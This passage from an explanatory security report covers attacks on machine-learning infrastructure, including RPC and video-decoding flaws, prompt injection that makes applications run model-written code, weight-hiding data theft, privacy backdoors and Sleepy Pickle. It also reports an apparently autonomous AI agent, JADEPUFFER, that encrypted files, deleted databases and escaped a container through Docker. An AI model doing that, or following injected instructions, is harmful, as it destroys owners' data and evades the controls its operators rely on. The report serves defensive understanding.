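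The flaw, CVE-2026-137567, affects builds b11450 to b12657 on machines that run the RPC server, which someone using llama.cpp on a single laptop is very unlikely to have started. The developers fixed the flaw in build b12658 on 24 November, two days before the security company VulnCheck published it, and nobody had reported an attack as of 27 November. Faisal scores the flaw 9.8, while ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) gives 9.3 under a newer version of the scoring system, so the two don't necessarily disagree.

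An earlier flaw in the same program also let a zero bypass a check that worked for ordinary values. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-34159*, the server skipped all its bounds checks when a particular field of a tensor was zero. The developers fixed this in build b8492. Faisal counts the November flaw as the third critical one in the RPC server in about five weeks. Underhill (2026) reports in *DEF CON 34* that researchers presented ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp as a whole at the DEF CON security conference in August.

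The maintainers warn in their documentation that the RPC server is "fragile and insecure" and tell users never to run it on an open network. This warning doesn't protect an organisation whose internal network is larger than its staff realise. An intruder who already controls one machine on that network can connect to the server from there.

### A video that could take over vLLM

Some models accept images and video as well as text. A user can send vLLM a link to a video, which the server downloads and decodes into frames for the model using the media libraries OpenCV and FFmpeg. FFmpeg's decoder for JPEG 2000, an image format, had a flaw that could make it write past the end of a buffer when given a malformed image.

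ASLR should have made this hard to exploit, but vLLM had a second flaw. If a user sent an invalid image, vLLM returned the image library's error message, which contained a memory address. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail* estimates that this reduced the number of addresses an attacker would have to try from 4 billion to about eight.

An attacker could therefore ask for the address first and then send a link to a malicious video. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the combination as critical because it needs no login and no action by anyone at the victim's organisation. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) adds that vLLM has no login by default and that the attack is feasible even when the operator requires a key.

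The flaw affects only servers that run a video model, in versions from 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1. The hospital's summariser reads text, so it would have been safe. If the hospital later let doctors attach ultrasound recordings, the summariser would depend on old media libraries that nobody at the hospital had chosen.

Attackers can also exploit flaws that let them write files to a server. MONAI Label is a server that uses a model to help medical staff mark up scans, so the hospital might well use it. Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026) reports that anyone who could reach the server could write files anywhere on it without logging in. Writing files this way may let an attacker run code, for example by adding a `.pth` file that Python executes when it starts. The flaw affects versions up to 0.8.5, and Suriq recommends 0.8.8. By 26 November 2026, the US cyber security agency CISA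 had added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to be using.

### Ray, which runs submitted code by design

An attacker can run code on an unprotected Ray cluster by submitting it as a job, without needing a pickle or a memory error. Ray spreads Python programs across many machines, and a job is a program that a user submits for the cluster to run. For years Ray had no login, so anyone who could reach the job interface could submit a job.

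In 2023 the security company Bishop Fox reported Ray's missing login as a flaw, which received the identifier CVE-2023-48022 and a severity score of 9.8. Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, disputed the CVE, arguing that Ray exists to execute code and belongs on a closed network.

Anyscale was right that running submitted code isn't a flaw in itself. But a login would have limited who could submit jobs, even though it wouldn't have limited what those jobs could do. Without one, a single wrong firewall setting was enough to give a stranger control of the whole cluster. Many security scanners also leave out disputed CVEs, so they didn't warn operators about this one.

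In March 2024 Oligo reported a campaign it named ShadowRay, which had targeted these clusters since at least September 2023. The attackers stole passwords and cloud credentials from compromised clusters and used the clusters' processors to mine cryptocurrency. In November 2025 Oligo described a second campaign, ShadowRay 2.0, in which the attackers used compromised clusters to find and infect others. Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign, though far fewer may have been compromised.

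CVE-2025-62593 let malicious websites reach Ray through a developer's browser. Developers often run Ray on a laptop, where it accepts requests only from the laptop itself, but the browser on that laptop runs scripts from every website the developer visits.

Browsers normally stop a website's scripts from communicating freely with other sites or programs. They tell sites apart by name, and each name points to a network address. In DNS rebinding, the owner of a malicious site changes the address behind its name after the page has loaded, so that the name points to the visitor's own machine. The browser still treats the script's requests as going to the malicious site, but they reach Ray on the visitor's machine.

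Ray's developers had expected attacks through the browser, so Ray rejected requests with a label that identified them as coming from one. But scripts in Firefox and Safari could change the label. If a developer opened a malicious page, or a harmless page with a malicious advertisement, a script could submit a job to the copy of Ray on their laptop.

This time Anyscale acknowledged the flaw and fixed it in November 2025 with Ray 2.52.0, which also introduced an optional login. The fix had been available for about nine months when SC Media reported in August 2026 that attackers were exploiting the flaw. The case also weakens Anyscale's earlier argument, because a laptop behind a working firewall could still receive a job from an attacker.

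### Applications that run what a model writes

Language models are unreliable at long calculations, and computers are very good at them. Many applications therefore ask the model to write a short program and then run the program to get the answer. In outline, the code looks like this:

```python
code = model.write_python("What is 12 plus 30?")
exec(code)
```

Here `model.write_python` stands for the step where the application adds the question to a prompt and sends the prompt to the model. The model replies with a line of Python, and `exec` runs it with the application's permissions. The table shows a few harmless requests, from the user's text to the result.

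| What the user sends | What the model may write | What the interpreter does |
|---|---|---|
| "What is 12 plus 30?" | `print(12 + 30)` | Prints 42 |
| "Print the word hello." | `print("hello")` | Prints hello |
| A letter to analyse, with a line in it asking for the word hello | `print("hello")` | Prints hello |

The second user has used the application to run code of their choice, as with the adding-up program in the first section, but here the model had to write the code. It might refuse a request that looked harmful, but it can't refuse all requests for code, because then the application wouldn't work. The last row is a case of prompt injection, in which the instruction came from whoever wrote the letter.

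*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng et al., 2024) was an early attempt to find out how common such flaws were. The study began with frameworks, the libraries that developers use to build these applications. Its tool, LLMSmith, searched a framework's source code for functions that execute code, such as `exec`. It then worked backwards through the functions that called them to check whether an outside user's text could reach them.

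The researchers found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks. Nineteen allowed code execution and one allowed reading or writing files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of the 20.

They then tested 51 applications that might be affected, using prompts to make each model produce code. They had to confirm that an application had run the code, because a language model can produce a convincing fake result without running anything. They succeeded against 17 applications, running code in 16 and inserting commands into a database query in the other.

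The study is better evidence of how the flaw arises than of how many applications have it today. The researchers picked applications that looked likely to be vulnerable, so the high proportion they found, a third, doesn't apply to applications in general. The study also describes the models and frameworks of 2023 and 2024. Since then, coding agents have made running model-written code much more common, and many developers now run that code in a separate container.

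### The attacks on Langflow

Langflow is a tool for building applications with language models by connecting blocks on a screen. Users can write their own blocks in Python, so Langflow has to be able to run code. The flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 and 2026 let strangers run code directly, without having to manipulate a model.

CVE-2025-3248 was in a feature that checked whether a user's code was valid. It was reachable without a login, and to check a function it had Python define it. Defining a function sounds harmless, since nothing has called it yet. But Python works out the default values of a function's inputs at the moment of definition:

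```python
def greet(word=print("hello")):
    pass
```

This prints hello even if no program ever calls `greet`. Someone without a login could therefore send Langflow code to check, and the check would run part of it. Langflow's developers fixed this in version 1.3.0 by requiring a login. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in May 2025. The following month, the security company Trend Micro described attackers using the flaw to add Langflow servers to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

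The second flaw, CVE-2026-33017, was in the feature that lets Langflow users make an application public so that visitors can run it without an account. The server was supposed to run the owner's saved version, but it would also run a replacement sent by the visitor, including any Python code in it. Requiring a login would have defeated the purpose of a public application, so the developers instead stopped the server from accepting visitors' versions.

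The security company Sysdig saw the first attacks on this flaw about 20 hours after its disclosure in March 2026. A hospital that installs updates once a week would have been too slow. Flowise, a similar tool, had a flaw that ran text from a settings field as JavaScript (CVE-2025-59528). Its developers published a fix in 2025, but attackers were still finding servers without it in April 2026.

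## What private data can injected code reach, and how does it get out?

Injected code in the hospital's training program can read several years of patient notes, and code in the summariser's server can read whatever staff are currently pasting in. The code can usually send this data to an outside machine over an ordinary web connection. If the hospital blocks such connections, the code may still be able to hide the data in the trained model or in the model's answers.

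### What one process can read

Suppose the hospital trains on 200,000 notes of about 2,000 characters each, and its model has 8 billion weights of two bytes each. The table shows how long injected code would take to send each kind of data over a 100-megabit-per-second connection.

| Data | Where the code finds it | Size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes used for training | The shared store, or the training program's memory | 400 MB | 32 seconds |
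| A day's requests from staff (1,000 notes) | The server's memory | 2 MB | Under a second |
| Model weights | The shared store, or the memory of the program that runs the model | 16 GB | About 21 minutes |
| Passwords and tokens | Environment variables and settings files | A few hundred bytes | Almost none |

Passwords and tokens are the smallest data injected code can reach, and often the most useful to an attacker. When they are stored in environment variables, the code can read them without opening a file, because the operating system gives each program a copy of its variables when it starts. Many cloud machines can also request temporary credentials from an internal address without a password, and injected code can make the same request.

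The hospital removes names from the notes before training, but this helps only if a thief can't reach the original export. That export is in the same shared store, and the training program's account can probably open it. Code in the server can record new notes, with names, for as long as it runs, without access to either copy. The weights are also worth stealing because they cost money to train, and they may contain some of the notes, since neural networks can memorise parts of their training data.

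Real attackers seem to look for credentials first. The malware in LiteLLM searched for them, and so did the agents that broke into Hugging Face. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on live LiteLLM gateways in which intruders harvested credentials, set up lasting access and mined cryptocurrency. A gateway is an attractive target because it holds its owner's keys for many model providers.

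Sending the data out is rarely difficult. Training machines usually have some internet access because they download models and packages. An upload to a well-known site, such as one to the public dataset that the agents used at Hugging Face, looks much like their normal traffic.

### Tokens that open other systems

An attacker may use a stolen token to enter a system that contains more tokens, then use those to enter other systems. A series of breaches in autumn 2026 shows how far an attacker can spread this way, although nobody has reported that the breaches began with code injection.

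Fireworks AI runs models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the thieves took billing information and secrets that gave access to other systems. Later that month they broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. They used this access to run their own program on those machines, which exposed more customer data, including datasets.

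One of the stolen keys belonged to Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* explains that the company had issued the key to Fireworks. The key gave access to an online store of traces, which are records of what coding agents had done for users. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that some of the traces contained credentials that nobody had removed.

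The attackers used one of these credentials to reach the servers behind Cursor's extension marketplace and replace Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, with a malicious copy. The copy tried to give them login access to developers' machines. It was available for about 11 hours on 29 October and exposed up to 5,000 developers, according to *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026). Those developers had no dealings with Fireworks.

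The attackers used Fireworks' valid credentials to enter a cloud environment Uber had built for the company. They read drivers' licence details without triggering Uber's alerts. Access with stolen but valid credentials is hard to distinguish from legitimate use. Stan (2026) reports in *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI* that state filings covered nearly 7,900 people by mid-November.

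Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, lost transcripts of users' chats with its AI in a breach. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) says that the breach affected fewer than 1% of workspaces and that most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them. Notion still advises affected customers to replace any password or key they had pasted into a chat. A victim may also be slow to learn what it has lost. On 2 November, Fireworks first told Notion about a small set of data that turned out to be artificial test data. On 6 November it warned that real customer data might be involved, and on 8 November it confirmed the final list.

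Companies that store their customers' keys create a similar risk. Braintrust, whose software tests AI applications, had a breach in 2026 that may have exposed the keys its customers use for paid access to AI models. SecurityWeek reports that the company had confirmed one affected customer, while three others had noticed suspicious jumps in their use of AI providers.

### When strangers share the machines

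The hospital might save money by training on a platform shared with other customers. An attacker could open an account on such a platform and submit a training job, without needing to inject code. The platform would run the attacker's code as a normal job, and the hospital would depend on the barriers between one customer's job and another's.

Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz tested these barriers on several platforms and published three reports in 2024. The first, in April, was on Hugging Face. *Cross-Tenant Data Leakage in Shared LLM Infrastructure* (tianpan.co, 2026) says the researchers combined a malicious pickle model with badly configured Kubernetes and could reach private models and datasets across the whole customer base. The second report was on Replicate, a service for running models. Both companies fixed the flaws.

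Wiz's *SAPwned* covers the third platform, SAP AI Core, in much more detail. The researchers signed up as an ordinary customer and submitted a training job, which ran in a container. All of the container's traffic had to pass through a proxy program, which blocked access to SAP's internal network. But SAP let customers choose which user account their container ran under, and it allowed them to choose the proxy's own account. The traffic rules exempted that account, so by choosing it the researchers could connect to anything on the internal network.

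Most of what the researchers found there required no password. Six file shares contained code and training datasets, sorted by customer. A server that collected logs exposed its settings, including a cloud key. A program for installing software exposed credentials for SAP's container image stores. It also accepted commands, which the researchers used to start a container with administrator rights over the whole cluster. This gave them access to other customers' models, data and cloud credentials.

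The proxy was a reasonable barrier, but SAP had very few defenses behind it. Wiz reported the flaws on 25 January 2024. SAP fixed the first of them about three weeks later, but the researchers used two new flaws to get around the fix. SAP had fixed all the flaws by 15 May, and Wiz says no customer data was compromised.

Unit 42 found that a custom training job in Google's Vertex AI could gain access to every data service in a customer's project, and that attackers could also copy models out. Google has fixed both flaws. A project usually belongs to one customer, so the extra access was mostly to that customer's own data. That would still be serious for a hospital that had loaded a stranger's model into a job.

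In 2025 Wiz found a weakness in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which many of these platforms use to connect containers to a machine's graphics processors. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a setup program with full privileges on the host, the machine running the containers. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that this program accepted settings from the container's image, which a customer can write, and that a malicious setting could make it load the customer's code. The customer would then control the host and everyone else's data and models on it.

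NVIDIA fixed the flaw (CVE-2025-23266, severity 9.0) in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit and published its advisory on 15 July 2025. Three days later, the US agency CISA listed no exploitation in its assessment, which is included in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*. Wiz had found a similar escape in the same toolkit a year earlier. Wiz concludes that containers are not a strong barrier and that platforms should add a stronger one, such as virtual machines. Containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, while each virtual machine has its own.

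Virtual machines have flaws too. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes one from October 2026 that let a virtual machine read the host's memory in the live sandboxes of Vercel, a company that runs customers' code. Researchers could also run code on the host, but only in laboratory tests. A month earlier, Cloudflare had fixed a simpler leak, described in The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Fixes Flaw That Let One Container Read Another Customer's Leftover Disk* (2026). A customer's container could read data that other customers' deleted containers had left on a shared disk, so an attacker would not have needed to break out of the container.

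### Hiding records in a model's weights

All of these thefts need a connection to the data or to the outside world, and a careful owner can block both. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) studies what malicious training code could still steal if it can't communicate with anyone while it runs. In the paper's scenario, the hospital trains a model with a stranger's code on a sealed machine. The hospital then wipes the machine, tests the model, finds it accurate and releases it. The stranger either receives the weights or can send the model inputs and see its answers.

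There seem to be no public reports of anyone doing this outside research. A thief whose code can open a connection has little reason to use this method, since sending the notes directly takes 32 seconds. The method matters most to organisations that have already isolated their training, and they might find it hard to notice.

The researchers' simplest method hides training records in the model's weights. Training programs have traditionally stored each weight as 32 binary digits, or bits. The last of these, called the low bits, matter very little, much as changing 0.4713829 to 0.4713052 would hardly affect most calculations. The malicious code trains the model normally, then overwrites the low bits of every weight with compressed and encrypted training records. Anyone with the finished weights and the encryption key can recover the records exactly.

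Two other methods work during training. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures the model's mistakes. The malicious code changes the loss to something like this:

`loss = mistakes − strength × |correlation(weights, secret)|`

Injected code can hide private data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a set of photographs, in a model's weights by adding a term to the loss. In one version, the term makes the weights gradually line up with the pixel values during training, and the attacker later converts the weights to shades, from black for the smallest to white for the largest. The other version penalises weights whose sign doesn't match the secret bit, so that a positive weight stands for 1 and a negative weight for 0. Programmers often add terms to the loss to keep weights small, so a person reading the code might not find the extra term strange.

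A fourth method hides the secret in the model's answers. Before training, the malicious code adds made-up inputs to the data, such as images that are blank except for one pixel, and gives them labels that encode the secret. The model memorises these labels while learning its real task. The thief can later generate the same inputs, send them to the model, and read the secret from its answers.

The study tested these methods on small photographs of objects, two collections of faces, online discussion posts and film reviews. The table gives one good result for each method. The three results for faces come from models that classify people by gender.

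| Method | What the thief recovered | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low bits | 57 megabits of compressed discussion posts, about 70% of the training set | +0.02 percentage points |
| Correlation | About 200 faces, recognisable but noisy | −0.16 |
| Signs | About 25 faces, almost perfect | +0.01 |
| Labels | 17 faces, recognisable | −0.50 |

Accuracy fell more on some other tasks. When the model had to recognise hundreds of individual people, the label method lowered accuracy by up to 3.7 points and the sign method by up to 2.6. An owner who had trained a comparison model without the injected code might notice a drop like that, but most owners would not have one.

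### How much a model can hold

A model with 100 million weights and 16 spare bits in each can hold 1.6 billion bits, or 200 megabytes. That is enough for about 100,000 of the hospital's notes, and all 200,000 would probably fit if they were compressed.

This figure depends on the 32-bit format, which many models no longer use. Converting the model to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, would keep only the first half of each 32-bit number and erase essentially all of the hidden data. Converting it to float16, another 16-bit format, might preserve up to three of the 16 hidden bits in each weight, or 37.5 megabytes in total, though rounding would damage some of them. The entire model takes up 100 megabytes at 8 bits per weight and 50 at 4 bits, so at least half of the 200 megabytes would not fit even if every bit held hidden data.

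Song and colleagues point out that the owner can also fill the low bits with random noise, which destroys anything hidden there without harming the model. Noise and rounding do little against the sign method, because changing a weight's low bits normally leaves its sign unchanged. The signs of 100 million weights can hold 12.5 megabytes, enough for about 6,000 notes. A thief who knew the final format in advance could also hide data in the lowest bits that remain after rounding, though fewer bits would be spare.

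The label method is much slower because the thief has to ask for the data piece by piece. In the study, each face had 2,500 pixels, with four bits for the brightness of each pixel. The gender model gave one of two answers, so each query revealed one bit, and each face took 10,000 queries.

A model that chooses between ten classes can reveal at most log2(10) bits per query, or about 3.3. Leaking one megabyte, which is 8 million bits, would therefore take at least 2.4 million queries, or four weeks at one query a second. The researchers got two bits per query from their ten-class model, which would raise the total to 4 million queries.

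A language model can reveal far more in one answer. If it chooses each token from 100,000 possibilities, a 500-token reply could in theory carry about 8,300 bits, so a megabyte might take about a thousand replies. Readable text would carry less, but the model could also repeat a patient's note word for word. The hospital has some protection as long as only its staff can use the summariser. If it puts the model on a public website, or publishes the weights for other hospitals, outsiders can start collecting the data.

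### Models that trap data during fine-tuning

Song's attacker has to control the training code, but *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) showed that altering a pretrained model's weights can be enough. When the victim downloads the model and fine-tunes it with code that hasn't been tampered with, some of their private examples end up stored in the weights.

The method uses the way training corrects a model's mistakes. A unit with two inputs, for instance, might multiply each input by a weight of 1, add the results and subtract 7. It outputs the result if positive and zero otherwise. An example with the values 3 and 5 gives 3 + 5 − 7 = 1, so the unit switches on.

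Training then adjusts each of the unit's weights in proportion to the matching value in the example that switched it on. If those values are 3 and 5 and the correction has a strength of 10, training subtracts 10 × 3 from the first weight, 10 × 5 from the second, and 10 from the constant.

| | First weight | Second weight | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 1 | −7 |
| After | −29 | −49 | −17 |
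| Change | −30 | −50 | −10 |

The attacker knows the original numbers because they wrote them. Dividing the first two changes by the third gives 3 and 5, the victim's private example.

Fine-tuning normally continues for thousands of steps, and later examples would overwrite this one. The attacker prevents that by making the correction very large. An example with the values 4 and 6 would have activated the original unit, but after the correction it gives −427, so the unit passes on zero and training doesn't change it. Feng and Tramèr compare this to a latch and call the unit a data trap.

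The trap closes only if the correction pushes the unit down, which happens when the model gets the captured example wrong. The attacker makes this likely by having the trap strongly favour an arbitrary answer. With 50 possible answers, the favoured one is wrong about 98% of the time. If it is right, the trap stays open, and the large corrections that follow can ruin the model.

Real models are much more complicated, and the researchers needed several numerical tricks to keep the traps working. They altered a vision model and BERT, an older language model, and fine-tuned both on small public datasets. Across their experiments, they recovered dozens of training examples, including the question "what must a las vegas blackjack dealer do when he reaches 16?" from BERT's weights. The altered models were less accurate than clean ones but still useful. The researchers reported only runs in which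 training had not broken down.

The attack assumes the victim updates all of the model's weights and trains it to sort inputs into classes. Many people use LoRA, a method that needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of new ones. Feng and Tramèr did not test LoRA, but traps in frozen weights could not capture data this way. The attacker also needs the fine-tuned weights to read whole examples from the vision model and BERT. Without those weights, the researchers recovered an image from a much simpler network using fewer than 10,000 queries.

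An attacker can find out whether a particular record was in the training data just by querying the model. Wen and colleagues (2024), in a paper also titled *Privacy Backdoors*, made this easier by altering image and language models before release. Knowing that a record was in the training data can reveal sensitive information. For example, anyone who learns that a person's notes were in a cancer clinic's training set can infer that the person was probably a patient there.

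Differential privacy is meant to limit such leaks by adding noise during training, so that no single record has much effect on the model. Its guarantee assumes a worst-case attack, and many developers accept a weak guarantee because they expect real attacks to fall well short of that worst case. Feng and Tramèr built altered models that came close to it, so a weak guarantee is a poor defence if the model comes from an untrusted source.

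The hospital's summariser writes text, so a later study is more relevant to it. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor in language models with 3 to 32 billion weights. After a victim fine-tunes such a model, the model's original provider can extract a substantial part of the private training data by querying it. The attack depends on a setting that makes the model learn to predict the questions in its training examples as well as the answers. Several popular training frameworks turn this setting on by default. At the hospital, the "question" in each example would be the patient's note. The experiments used four models and two datasets. Like the other attacks on fine-tuning, this one has apparently been confined to research.

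### Leaks between users in the same batch

A model server often groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and calculates the answers together, because this makes better use of the processors. If ten doctors ask for summaries at once, their notes may go through the model in the same batch, but the calculations for different requests should never mix.

*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) shows that altering a model's structure can leak data between users whose requests are processed in the same batch. The attack adds a few operations to a model in ONNX, a format that describes a model as a chain of mathematical operations. The added operations check for a trigger at the start of a request and, when it appears, copy another user's data into the attacker's place in the batch. If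 a hospital used such a model, a clerk could type the trigger and receive the summary of a patient in another department.

Copying another user's answer works every time, because the added operations only have to move it. Stealing the question is harder, since the model has already begun processing it. The attack therefore makes the model repeat the victim's question before answering, then copies the answer. In tests on three language models, altering the best layer made them repeat the question in 88% to 100% of attempts, compared with 5% to 8% for unaltered models.

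The attacker needs to change the model before the victim deploys it and be able to send it requests. They can't choose whose requests share a batch with theirs, so the attack is a poor way to spy on one particular person and better suited to collecting data from whichever users happen to share the batch.

The researchers also wrote a program that checks whether one user's input can affect another's output, and ran it on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face. It proved 361 of them safe for the input sizes tested and found leaks in 269. The results for the other 1,050 were inconclusive, partly because the program can't yet analyse every kind of model.

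The 269 leaks were accidental. They came from a standard operation that rounds numbers to save memory and chooses its scale based on the whole batch, so one user's unusually large value can slightly change how the model rounds everyone else's. The researchers say this would be difficult to exploit, and it reveals much less than a deliberate backdoor would. Still, it suggests that users' data within a batch is less separate than most operators assume.

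### Sleepy Pickle

Code that runs while a model loads can also change the model in memory. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* calls this Sleepy Pickle. An ordinary malicious pickle carries the code, which alters the model and then finishes without searching the machine or contacting anyone. The model appears to work as usual.

The code can change the weights, or it can replace one of the model's functions. Python lets a program do this while it is running:

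```python
def summarise(note):
    return note[:20]

original = summarise

def summarise(note):
    print("hello")
    return original(note)
```

The original function returns the first 20 characters of a note. The second replaces it under the same name, prints hello, and then calls the original, so the rest of the program still gets the same result.

Trail of Bits built a version that recorded users' data instead of printing a word. When a secret trigger word appeared in the input, the model included everything it had recorded in its answer. At the hospital, a thief could put the trigger in a referral letter, but they would also need to see the resulting summary, so this attack would suit an insider better than a stranger.

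The data leaves through the same connection that carries every other summary, so a firewall that looks for unusual destinations wouldn't flag it. Trail of Bits also says that tools for detecting leaked data can't prevent this. That seems too strong, since a filter on the server's replies might catch one that contained fifty patients' names, unless the malicious code had disguised them.

The altered model exists only in memory. Any pickle that the same program loads can alter the model, so if the malicious code came from a different pickle, comparing the weights on disk with the original would reveal nothing. Keeping everything in memory also limits the thief, because restarting the server erases the recorded notes, and the attack works again only if the server reloads the malicious file. A large service may run dozens of copies of a model, and a trigger would return only what one copy had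 recorded.

Trail of Bits published Sleepy Pickle in June 2024 as a proof of concept, and there seem to be no reports of criminals using it. The thief only needs the hospital to load one malicious pickle file, which attackers already know how to arrange, whereas the other attacks on models require the thief to control the training or design a special network.

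## How does injected code make a machine learning system fail?

The permissions that let injected code copy the hospital's patient notes usually let it do other damage too. An account that can read training data can often delete it, and code inside the training program can stop the program or change its calculations. The times in the table are rough because they depend on how closely the owners watch their machines.

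| Failure | What the injected code does | First sign | When an operator would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash or outage | Stops a program, or leaves it waiting forever | An error message, or no answers | Within minutes |
| Computing power taken for other uses | Runs the attacker's program beside the owner's | Slower jobs or a higher bill | After days or months |
| Destroyed or encrypted data | Deletes or overwrites files | A file that won't open | When someone next needs the file |
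| Silent corruption | Changes a calculation but lets it continue | Poor results that look like ordinary mistakes | After weeks, or never |

### Programs that crash or hang

Crashing a server takes less skill than running code on it, and a clumsy attack on a memory flaw like those in llama.cpp will usually just crash the server.

Injected code can halt a large training run by stopping a single process. Each process works on part of the data, and they all combine their corrections to the model before starting the next step, so if one stops, the others can't continue. If the process crashes, it leaves an error message, and monitoring software can restart the job. A hang is harder to spot because the processes are still running, and the owner keeps paying for every processor while they wait.

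Operators soon see that a run has stopped, but they may not suspect an attack, because large training runs often stop without one. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors, or about one every three hours, according to *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. If failures rise in proportion to the number of processors, a run on 1,024 of them would stop about every two days without any attack, and one extra crash a week would hardly stand out.

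### Miners on LiteLLM gateways

Attackers who want to steal computing power need the machine to keep working. Gund and Maniath (Microsoft, 2026) trace one attack on a live LiteLLM gateway.

Microsoft is confident that the attackers came in through the exposed gateway, and says they probably did so by combining two flaws. CVE-2026-42271, in a LiteLLM feature for testing connections to outside tools, let a logged-in user run commands on the server. CVE-2026-48710, in the web framework Starlette, could let a request bypass the login in some setups.

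The attackers' code first searched the gateway's environment variables for anything that looked like a key or password and sent what it found to an outside machine. It then downloaded a program disguised as an ordinary Linux service and prepared the machine for mining cryptocurrency. It searched for other people's miners and deleted the scheduled tasks that would have restarted them, so the attackers evidently expected to find rivals there. Finally, they used a stolen database password to copy the gateway's records of models and keys, and added their own login key so they could return.

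The attackers tuned the machine's main processor for mining. A gateway only forwards requests, so its users might notice little difference. On a training machine, the same program could do more harm, because the main processor prepares data for the graphics processors, which would sit idle if the data came late. Microsoft also found a miner in an attack on Kestra, a tool that runs automated workflows. In a third attack, on a document search system called RAGFlow, the attackers stole keys, but Microsoft found no miner.

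Attackers can also take computing power by stealing keys and running models on the owner's account. They don't always need to steal a key. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that 9.6% of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet accepted a default key or required none. According to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*, decoy servers run by Wiz, the company behind that finding, have recorded both mining and attempts to steal credentials, so the attack that Microsoft traced was not an isolated case.

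This sort of theft can go on for a long time. The ShadowRay attackers had been using other people's Ray clusters for about six months when Oligo Security exposed them. An owner with a spending limit might notice within hours, while one who only checks the monthly bill could take weeks.

### Deleted and encrypted files

A criminal case in Beijing shows how much damage one command can do, although it didn't involve injected code. Sina's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports that a company had moved an engineer's department to a new cluster and told its staff they were no longer allowed to use the old one. The engineer's old password still worked, and on 3 September 2024 he logged in and entered a command that deleted another department's folder.

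The command ran for more than 17 hours before the company's technicians traced it to his computer and stopped it. It affected about 89 terabytes, including models that generate 3D objects and their training data, and halted that department's projects. In June 2026 an appeal court upheld his prison sentence of five years and ten months. Code injected into a program running under that engineer's account could have issued the same command, and the cluster would have run it in the same way.

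Ransomware encrypts files so that the victim has to pay for the key. Sysdig described two campaigns by an attacker it calls JADEPUFFER, which it believes was an AI agent working without human direction. Both started on a Langflow server, which the attacker entered through the old flaw in the feature that checks a user's code (CVE-2025-3248).

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) reports that in the earlier campaign, the agent used the Langflow server to launch an attack on a separate company database. It encrypted 1,342 configuration entries, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It never saved the key, so paying the ransom would not have recovered them. The agent then deleted whole databases. However, the database it attacked was open to the internet, and the agent logged in with an administrator's password of unknown origin, so it may not have needed Langflow to get in.

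The later campaign, in July 2026, is a clearer case of ransomware arriving through a machine learning component. Clark's *JADEPUFFER evolves* (2026) describes the agent returning to the same server with a program designed to encrypt about 180 file types, including checkpoints, training datasets and safetensors files. The safetensors format keeps malicious code out of a model file, but an attacker can still encrypt the file.

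The agent's code was running inside a container, isolated from the files it was trying to reach. But the container had access to Docker, the software that starts containers on the host machine, so the agent could start a new container with full access to the host. It wrote six scripts in about five and a half minutes, correcting each one after it failed.

It is less certain how much the campaign destroyed. Clark's step-by-step account ends with a script that would start the encryption and then count the encrypted files, but it gives no count. The server may also have been a decoy, since Clark mentions text planted for an intruder to read. The campaign is good evidence that someone has built ransomware to target AI companies and tried to use it, but not that a company lost its models this way.

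Victims with a recent copy of a trained model can restore it, although Clark argues that victims can't simply do so. The program couldn't send data out, so its owner couldn't threaten to publish anything, and a victim with good backups could have ignored the ransom note. Backups on the same machine would not have helped, because the program encrypts everything it can reach. If the training data is also on that machine, the victim has to rebuild it before training can start.

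### Training that quietly goes wrong

Corruption does the most damage when training appears to continue normally. For example, suppose a model has a single weight whose best value is 3, and the model's error is the square of the weight's distance from 3. Each training step calculates the slope of the error curve, which is 2 × (weight − 3), multiplies it by a number called the learning rate, which an engineer chooses, and subtracts the result from the weight.

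If the weight starts at 0, the slope is −6, and with a learning rate of 0.6 the first step moves the weight to 3.6. That is slightly too far, and the next steps bring it back. Suppose injected code secretly doubles every correction.

| Learning rate | Corrections | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Normal | 0 | 0.6 | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| 0.1 | Doubled | 0 | 1.2 | 1.92 | 2.35 |
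| 0.6 | Normal | 0 | 3.6 | 2.88 | 3.02 |
| 0.6 | Doubled | 0 | 7.2 | −2.88 | 11.23 |

At a learning rate of 0.6, doubling the corrections makes the weight swing further from 3 at every step, while at 0.1 it brings the weight closer to 3 sooner. An engineer who saw training fail at 0.6 and recover at 0.1 would naturally conclude that 0.6 had been a bad choice. If the log still showed corrections of the normal size, the engineer would have little reason to look for another cause.

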